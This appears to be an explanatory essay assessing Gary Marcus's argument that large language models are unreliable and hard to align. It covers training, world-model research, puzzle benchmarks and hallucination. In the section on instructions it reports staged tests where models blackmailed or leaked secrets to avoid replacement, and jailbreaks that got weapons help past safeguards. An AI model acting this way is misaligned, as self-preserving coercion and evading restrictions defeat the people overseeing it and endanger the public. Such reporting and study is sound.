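# The Case That Large Language Models Are Unreliable, Unpredictable and Hard to Align

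## What do critics claim about large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, a loose group of scientists, philosophers and writers has argued that these models are flawed in a way that more development along the same lines won't fix. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He argues that LLMs are unreliable by nature and that nobody can predict when they will fail, so nobody can make them follow human values dependably.

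Judging that argument takes some knowledge of the machinery, because most of its steps are claims about how the machinery works.

### How developers make and run a language model

Developers start by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the network over a very large collection of text. At every position, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a training program looks up which token did. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 0.7 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The program then shifts the network's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) slightly to lower the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text.

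Nobody enters facts or rules by hand during training. If the finished network can handle French grammar or long division, it learned to because doing so lowered the penalty for wrong predictions. That penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the network can learn a falsehood that people often repeat just as it learns a fact. In most writing about a topic like the boiling point of water, though, the most likely continuation is also true.

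A network that has only been pretrained will continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with five more questions. Developers change this in post-training by training the network on examples of good answers, collecting ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and adjusting the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. They also reward it automatically where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Post-training alters the same weights as pretraining, and the network still produces probabilities for the next token, but these no longer simply reflect what people tend to write.

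To build a product, a developer then writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in plain text, such as "You are an assistant for a bank. Do not give tax advice." The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Post-training gives the system prompt a strong influence on the output. A developer can add filters outside the model, but no separate component inside it enforces the instructions, and Marcus relies heavily on this point.

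Producing the answer usually involves a random draw. The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at *T* = 1 the program picks the first 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. At *T* = 0.5 the first candidate's share rises to 87%, and it approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so an unlucky draw early on affects everything after it. This is one reason the same question can get different answers.

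On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, acts on that text. The Infobae column *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is whatever stands outside, reads each slip, runs the errand and controls what information goes back in. The errand might be searching the web, sending an email or changing a company's database. A bad prediction that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chat window can therefore delete a file when the model is used as an agent.

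### Three complaints

Marcus tends to press his complaints all at once, but they are different complaints and they call for different evidence.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times to rescale a recipe from six people to four, and it gets the quantities right nine times. The model has the capability, meaning that it can do the task at least some of the time. But it lacks reliability, which means doing what it can do consistently across repeated runs and small changes in conditions.

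An unreliable system can still be predictable. A car that never starts below freezing is unreliable, but its owner can plan around it. Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* describes a less predictable failure. Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet, and it made up a chicken named Henrietta. The example is old and the request was leading, but the invented chicken appeared in the same confident prose as the facts about Marcus's career, so a reader who didn't know him would have had no way to tell which sentence to distrust.

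The third complaint is about alignment, which means acting on the intentions and values that developers, users or society want the system to act on. Suppose a shop's system prompt forbids its chatbot to promise refunds, and the chatbot turns down every customer until one pleads for long enough that it promises him a refund. The earlier refusals show that it was able to follow the instruction, but the instruction didn't ensure that it would. This is often a reliability problem too, but a system might also pursue the wrong aim with perfect consistency, which some critics of AI fear.

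### Marcus's argument, step by step

Marcus has not laid out his case as a proof. Assembled from his essays and remarks since 2025, it goes roughly like this:

1. Training a network to predict text does not give it a dependable world model, that is, an internal representation of things, their states and their causes that it can consult and update.
2. Without such a model, a system cannot check whether a statement is true or what an action will lead to.
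3. Instructions are then only more text to continue, and they do not bind.
4. More data and computing power will not cure this, so LLMs cannot be dependably aligned.

Marcus's June 2025 essay *LLMs* cites a long exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her own work and got replies claiming knowledge of pieces the program had probably never opened. Marcus adds that this wasn't lying, because an LLM has no intentions; it was putting words together in context. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the point more generally in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high scores on standard tests show increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation, which they distinguish from the flexible competence in new situations that "general intelligence" used to mean.

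The word "dependable" means that Marcus has to show only that a model's picture of the world fails too often, not that the model has no such picture. That makes the claim more plausible, but also harder to refute, because any silly mistake can count in its favour. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a 2022 reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs Marcus as inferring from ridiculous mistakes that models lack a faculty called world-modelling. It disputes this inference on the grounds that people don't have such a faculty in any clean form either, but have messy habits of thought that at their best approximate one.

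The second step is easier to accept, at least for a model working alone. A system with a record of Marcus's household could check the sentence about a pet chicken named Henrietta against it, but a system with only probabilities can only estimate how well the sentence fits, and the detail is quite plausible in a friendly biography. Similarly, a system has to foresee what a command will do to avoid doing harm. The step needs restating for agents, because they can search the web and run tests, so some of the checking can now take place outside the model.

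On the third step, Marcus concludes in a June 2025 essay that "Claude doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them." He cites two kinds of failure. First, Anthropic tells Claude not to help with biological weapons, but people have got such help through jailbreaking (wording a request to get around the restrictions). Second, Anthropic researchers tested models from several developers in staged office scenarios. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals, often against direct commands.

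That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The tests show that instructions sometimes fail, but not that a missing world model causes the failure, and using blackmail to avoid replacement would seem to take some grasp of consequences. The journalist Kelsey Piper has also objected that calling models mere next-word predictors describes pretraining and leaves out the later training in which developers teach them to follow instructions. That training can create a strong tendency to comply without guaranteeing it, so "do not bind" is fair if it means that instructions sometimes fail, but not if it means that they have no effect. Anthropic had also not seen this behaviour in real deployments when it published the tests, as Marcus acknowledged. By October 2026 he no longer had to rely on staged scenarios. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026)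 cites press reports of actual incidents involving agents at Anthropic, after earlier ones at OpenAI.

The last step is a forecast, which Marcus put most bluntly on stage in December 2025, in remarks reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. "You can't really align them," he said, mentioning LLMs' lack of world models. He said that developers tell them not to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact) or harm people, and they do that anyway, "or at least potentially" in the case of harm. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he had argued that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Someone could accept the first three steps as a description of today's models but reject this one, arguing that training has reduced the fault and will keep reducing it.

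The critics' case also contains a tension, because Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, seems to blame a different cause, which is that LLMs are probabilistic. He writes that classical, deterministic AI follows instructions and that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment), so the field should perhaps start over and make determinism its central mission. But a route planner's safety owes little to a rich understanding of the world. The planner applies an explicit procedure to a map and can do nothing except give directions. Literal determinism is also easy to achieve in an LLM. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw (small variations in the hardware aside), but a model that makes up a fact in response to a prompt will then make up the same fact every time. Marcus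 presumably wants software whose behavior follows from rules that somebody can read beforehand. This is a much stronger demand, and route planners meet it partly because they do so little.

### What Marcus wants done about it

The June 2025 essay ends with four options for society. The first is to keep adding data and longer prompts and hope that honesty emerges. The second is to shut down LLMs, or at least some uses of them, until researchers have fixed the problems. The third is for governments to make companies answer for major harms, as California's bill SB-1047 would have done for catastrophes had the governor not vetoed it. The fourth is to build different architectures that obey instructions. Marcus thought the first option had almost no chance of taming LLMs. He thought society was almost as unlikely to choose the second, given the money at stake and the fear of China, and he didn't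 expect the third in the United States any time soon. He saw new architectures as the best hope, though few people wanted to fund them.

Fifteen months later he had moved towards the option he had written off. In his boycott essay of September 2026, he called for people to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", his term for AI that people cannot trust or align. He had changed his position partly because of statements from within the industry. He quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. In October he demanded a recall of internet-connected agents, like the recall of cars with defective brakes.

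### Where the view comes from

Marcus made a version of this argument long before large language models existed. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he asked whether the neural networks of the day could learn rules that hold for every member of a class. In his simplest test, he trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0, such as 1010 and 0100. When he then entered 1111, the network generally returned 1110, while people who see the same examples nearly always answer 1111.

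Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, the chapter that reports the experiment, traces this to the learning procedure. Backpropagation, the standard method, changes the weight on a connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the input unit at its start. If that unit is always 0, the weight never changes. On the output side, the procedure adjusts the connections into each unit without regard to what the other output units should be doing, so the network cannot apply what it has learned about the first three columns to the fourth. Marcus stressed that the network had not malfunctioned. The last digit is never 1 in the training data, and the network extended that pattern in a way that was mathematically sound but differed from how people would do it. He found the same thing with a network that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had built to predict sentences. After training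 on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Elman replied with a case in which the network did generalise, but Marcus thought it was the wrong kind of case because it stayed within the range of the training examples and did not involve a rule that gives each input its own output.

Present LLMs complete the blicket sentence without trouble, using an architecture, the transformer, that can copy an unfamiliar word from earlier in a passage. The experiment itself therefore does not carry over to them, but the broader suspicion remains that networks do well near their training data and go wrong, in ways people would not, outside it. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of his book, Marcus (2003) denies claiming that all neural networks must fail and says that he could not rule out alternatives nobody had yet proposed.

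By 2012 Marcus was criticising deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* quotes his New Yorker article of that year, in which he called the technique "only part of the larger challenge" and said it had no good way to represent causes or draw logical inferences. He was not against using it, and in Nautilus in December 2018 he called it "a terrific tool" for recognising syllables and objects, though no panacea. Throughout, he has proposed much the same remedy, which is to join networks to explicit symbols and rules.

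### How other critics differ

People often group Marcus with other sceptics, though they agree on little. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks text prediction won't produce an adequate world model. But he expects networks to learn one from video and other sensory data, while Marcus thinks symbols are needed. The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other colleagues gave the debate its most famous phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that a model stitches together forms of words without reference to what the words are about, and that readers supply the meaning. They worry less about whether future systems can be controlled than about present bias, environmental harm and misplaced trust.

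Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share the complaint about reliability but are less alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, and to manage its faults with ordinary engineering and regulation. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, is more pessimistic about alignment than any of them. He argues that however capable a model is, the results of any finite set of tests are consistent with countless ways it might behave later, so no amount of testing can show that it has the right goals.

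Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think instead that the danger grows as AI becomes more competent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that present methods would give a superhuman AI goals that nobody chose, and that it would pursue them all too well. Marcus reviewed the book and was not persuaded that AI would cause human extinction, because humans are too diverse, too widely spread and too resilient. He wrote in the boycott essay that the problem with the machines is that they are too unreliable to deserve trust, not that they are "too smart". He considers the probability of doom low and the probability of dystopia high. Both camps can therefore ask for a pause while disagreeing about what would make it safe to end one. More reliable machines would address much of Marcus's concern but might look more dangerous to Yudkowsky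 and Soares.

### Unreliable today, or unreliable by nature?

Marcus's statements point both ways on whether the unreliability is inherent or fixable. In *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*, he calls generative AI "an inherently unreliable technology", while granting that it has practical uses such as coding. Yet he wants to recall agents "until they can be fixed", and would lift his proposed ban if the companies corrected their problems. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a November 2026 post mostly about the industry's finances, he maintains that the systems "remain poor at following instructions" but allows that there is an argument that things are improving, perhaps too slowly to justify the investment.

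Critics can show that models are unreliable today by running them and counting the failures, though the count goes out of date with each new model. The claim that models are unreliable by nature needs an argument from how they work, which the four steps try to provide. A long run of failures gives that argument some support but can't replace it.

"By nature" has a weak and a strong reading. In *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“*, an interview for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the journalist Stephan sums up Marcus's position as saying that LLMs will never be *completely* reliable, however much data they get. This weak reading is probably true, but surgeons and bridges aren't completely reliable either. Justifying a recall or a boycott requires the strong reading, that LLMs will keep failing too often, or in ways too hard to foresee, for the jobs people want to give them.

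A flaw in the nature of language models may not apply equally to the products built on them. In a November 2026 interview reported by Infobae, Marcus said that since late 2023 companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming, much as he had long recommended, and that nobody wants to admit it. If he is right, people are no longer using a language model alone. Engineers regularly build reliable systems from unreliable parts by including something that catches errors before they do damage. A flaw in the model would then affect the product only to the extent that the surrounding program fails to catch the resulting errors.

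## Do language models lack a model of the world?

Marcus's argument begins with the claim that training a network to predict text doesn't give it a dependable world model. Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks trained on tiny worlds, such as a board game or a street map, because researchers know exactly what a correct model of those worlds would contain. Nobody has a complete list of what an LLM ought to know about the actual world, so the evidence on commercial systems is less direct.

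### What would count

A satnav has a world model in the plainest sense, because it stores streets and junctions and updates the car's position after every turn. A neural network has no labelled map that anyone can open, so researchers have to look for a world model indirectly. They can train a probe, a small separate program, to read the position off the network's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs). If the probe works, the activations contain that information. Researchers can then alter those activations and check whether the output changes to match, which would show that the network uses the information. Or they can test the outputs alone for consistency, for example by checking whether the network allows the same next turns after two routes that end at the same corner.

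Good prediction does not show that a language model has a model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Much ordinary text is probably similar, since the next word can often be predicted from the last few sentences without keeping track of where each person in the scene is.

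Vafa and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They treat a world as a set of states with rules for moving between them. If a sequence of moves *s* leads to a state *q*, then a network has recovered the world only if, for every such pair,

*L*(network, *s*) = *L*(world, *q*)

Here *L*(world, *q*) is the set of all continuations that the rules allow from *q*, and *L*(network, *s*) is the set that the network would produce after *s*. In practice, a continuation counts if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1%. The standard has two parts, called compression and distinction. Compression means that sequences leading to the same state must get the same continuations, and distinction means that the network must tell different states apart.

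### Othello

The defenders' classic example is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white disks on an 8×8 board and flip the ones they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves. It never received a picture of the board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this is hard because the position changes so much during a game. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to detect from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty, and the probes did so with high accuracy. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, in some cases the network's moves changed to fit that position.

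*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a much simpler probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, works well if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. This largely removed the worry that the earlier probes, which were small neural networks, might have been working out the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also steer the network's moves by adding and subtracting the corresponding activation patterns. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the finding to several other models, with up to 99% accuracy.

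So prediction can produce an internal picture of at least a small world. The quality of that picture seems to depend on the training data. When Vafa and colleagues ran their consistency tests on two networks from the original study, the one trained on computer-generated games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games cover much less of what can happen.

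There is similar evidence from actual LLMs. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that simple probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models as they process the places' names. However, that doesn't show that the models use the coordinates, and Llama 2 is now an old model.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The critics' best-known evidence is also from 2024 and also concerns networks that are small by present standards. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network, trained only on shortest routes, produced the true shortest path 97% of the time. A satnav can reroute after an unexpected turn, but when the researchers forced a random legal turn on this network at 1% of steps, the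 share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% of steps, it fell to 8%.

Another network, trained on 91 million random walks through the city, handled detours much better but still failed the compression test for about half the locations. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether a good map with occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate and redrew the map. The result looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real street map.

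Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network after all. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the activation pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another one near the goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move was then right for the new location in more than half of the trials. They also found that the activations represent the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

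They trace the illegal turns to a fault in tracking the taxi's position. The network has 1,600 dimensions for storing patterns, but it stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly in 244 of them, so the patterns overlap and interfere. Late in a long ride, with the goal still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network then produces a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Positions this late in a ride and this far from the goal make up only 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of test positions.

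Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In all of them, including the 94 that had failed the compression test, the model's activations represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, when the continuation took the taxi into the kind of long ride where tracking breaks down. Artificially strengthening the pattern for the correct position raised the share of test rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

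Other researchers have improved the network itself. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used a network with fewer parameters but many layers, and an added training task of predicting its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared several of these versions:

| Training data and method | Intersections readable from activations | Streets recovered by a probe | Rides with no illegal turn | Success with detours |
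|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller network, added task | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

Neither side seems to have clearly won. The network trained on shortest routes has a poor map, as Vafa and colleagues said, even though its routes look excellent. The networks trained on random walks have good maps but don't use them dependably. Marcus could fairly reply that he had specified "dependable" from the start. But the new diagnosis is much less gloomy than the old one, because better data and training can reduce faults in tracking.

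### From Kepler to Newton

The same disagreement has arisen over models trained on planetary orbits. Kepler could predict the orbits from their shapes, while Newton explained them by a force, and his force law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planetary positions were almost perfect (an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's mechanics.

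The network did badly. The researchers ran its force predictions through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. It returned a different nonsensical formula for each of the other four samples. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison program, and the search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions every time.

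Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original study's set-up, which cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, nothing indicated to the network that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After 20 billion tokens it had only partly learned which bins were close together, and without distances it couldn't have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They report that when they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

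This shows that a transformer can learn the deeper law, so the architecture doesn't rule it out. It gives less reason to expect that a transformer will do so by default. Liu and colleagues knew what they wanted the network to find, and they chose the restriction because Newton's equations require only the present and the immediate past. Someone training an LLM on the whole internet can't choose a suitable restriction for every subject at once.

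The 2025 study also included a small test of actual LLMs. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path at 450 points, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for its size at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, even though Newton's law must appear many thousands of times in the training data. But the test covered only five solar systems. The researchers also didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so a poor answer may just mean that a model failed to guess what the numbers represented. Newer models have since replaced all three.

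### Puzzles and reasoning models

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by a team at Apple in June, became the most widely discussed evidence on the critics' side. It tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

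Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored near zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no meaningful difference, which is perhaps the strongest evidence in these results that the models lacked more than an idea of how to start.

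Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that many of these failures came from the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves run into output limits, and that models sometimes cut them short on purpose. When he instead asked for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

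Apple's researchers then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. With eight disks, the models typically made their first error around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of space. Lawsen himself calculated that they would run out only at 12 or 13 disks.

A small error rate would explain some of this collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake in only about 8% of attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed in 77%. A person would also struggle to write out 255 moves without a mistake, and that wouldn't show that they had failed to understand the puzzle. A small error rate explains the results on River Crossing less well, because the puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs. A model that was right on 99% of moves would solve it about nine times out of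 ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at it, although it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing. If so, the failure would fit Marcus's old complaint that networks do badly away from their training data.

Marcus also cited a survey of published failures by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, as evidence that reasoning is still deeply flawed. He disclosed that Noah Goodman had once worked at his first startup. The survey helps show where models go wrong, but it can't support so broad a conclusion. Song, Han and Goodman say they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do. A collection of failures also can't show how often models fail, because it leaves out the successes.

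### A new game without instructions

Newer models have made the most striking progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that comes closer to what Marcus seems to mean. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It puts a model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to discover what its actions do, which amounts to building a small world model on the spot. People can solve all the environments, but the best score among leading models at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the standard harness it applies to every developer's model.

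Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point gap came from the harness. This may be related to the weakness Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network, which was in keeping track of the current state, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. The 62.7% is the fairer number for judging progress, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems cannot work out an unfamiliar environment.

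Critics can reply, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do in their essay on general intelligence, that developers can train for benchmarks and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. The essay recalls a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly about people. This is a fair point, but behaviour can't prove that a system lacks a world model either. The taxi network made absurd mistakes even though it had a nearly complete map inside it. This weakens Marcus's case, since he has mostly argued from bad behaviour.

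### The argument with Scott Alexander

Marcus defended this inference in June 2022 against Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they need true intelligence, a bigger model of the same sort does those tasks, and Marcus finds new ones. As evidence, Alexander took six published prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and gave them to a later version, which got four clearly right.

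In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted the tally but not the conclusion. He and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had meant their examples to illustrate general weaknesses, such as poor physical and social reasoning. Marcus argued that a larger model had seen more text and so matched more patterns, but he saw "zero qualitative change" and no sign that it had acquired a model of the world. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old version got wrong, so he would have missed any that only the new version got wrong. When Davis ran their full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding. He also asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered that this would take nine months because a new cow had to be born.

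Alexander's prediction that the errors would go away held up well, but his explanation of why they would held up less well. He offered a reader called Vitor a bet that image generators would learn to follow complicated prompts by June 2025, and later announced that he had won. He had expected the next systems to be bigger and "otherwise basically no different", but developers have since also added a great deal of post-training, long written reasoning and outside tools.

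### Marcus's forecasts and bets

In his reply to Alexander, Marcus offered his own bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same architecture with more data. He allowed that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt. He was right on the substance. In the 2024 study, for example, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 small puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues would fit.

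His broader predictions have been less accurate. His 2012 doubts about logical inference look dated now that he and his co-authors acknowledged in 2026 that LLMs have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. His more recent view that LLMs had reached diminishing returns looks wrong for ARC-AGI-3 at least, where the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. In general, he has correctly predicted that errors would remain but underestimated what models would learn to do despite them.

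Two other bets don't settle much yet. In 2022 Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2029, but Musk never accepted. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, which is still open. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and the ARC-AGI-3 results favour Brundage on that task. Others are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Nearly everyone would fail those, so a win for Marcus wouldn't necessarily show anything about world models.

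### What would prove him wrong?

Marcus wrote in 2022 that he could retire if LLMs ever stopped being inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he didn't say how anyone would know. A determined examiner could find lots of failures in any person within a day, so finding that many in an LLM can't be the test. Marcus also exempted LLMs joined to symbolic systems. Most current products can run code and keep notes, so he can attribute their successes to the code and still blame their failures on the language model.

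A fair test would close both gaps in advance. In 2020, Marcus and Davis sorted GPT-3's failures into six kinds: failures of biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. After a model's training had ended, a neutral tester could write new questions of each kind and word each one several ways. The tester would then put them repeatedly to the model, without tools, and to careful people under the same conditions. The test should also include the old questions, to catch the backsliding that Davis worried about. If the model made no more errors than the people in any category, and the same held for later models, the first step of the argument would be false in the only sense that matters to the argument. If the model did much worse, Marcus would have his evidence of unreliability, but someone would still need to examine the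 model's internals, as Beckmann and colleagues did, before he could attribute the errors to a missing world model.

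## Why do language models state falsehoods, and can it be stopped?

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Gary Marcus suggests a possible source for ChatGPT's false claim that he has a pet chicken named Henrietta. Another Gary, Gary Oswalt, illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in its title. Marcus gives a similar explanation for a chatbot's false claim that Harry Shearer, an American comedian, is a British actor. Many entertainers are British, so the word "British" often appears near the kinds of words that describe Shearer.

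This may explain where a particular falsehood came from, but not why the model supplied a pet instead of saying that it didn't know of one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer so far in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that most tests of finished models then reward guessing.

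### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that is easier than writing, which is to judge whether a plausible statement is valid. Half the statements in their imagined test are true ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The main result assumes that the training text contains no errors at all:

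error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and the misjudgement rate is how often it fails the test. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the shares of real text and of the model's own output that the model rates above the threshold.

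A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it will generate that statement with that probability. If it gives true statements probabilities below the threshold, it generates them less often than they appear in real text and has to generate other statements in their place. When δ is small, those other statements must also lie below the threshold. True statements can account for little of this replacement output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of it is false.

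Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore misjudges the true half of the test, a misjudgement rate of 50%. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is indeed wrong 99.7% of the time.

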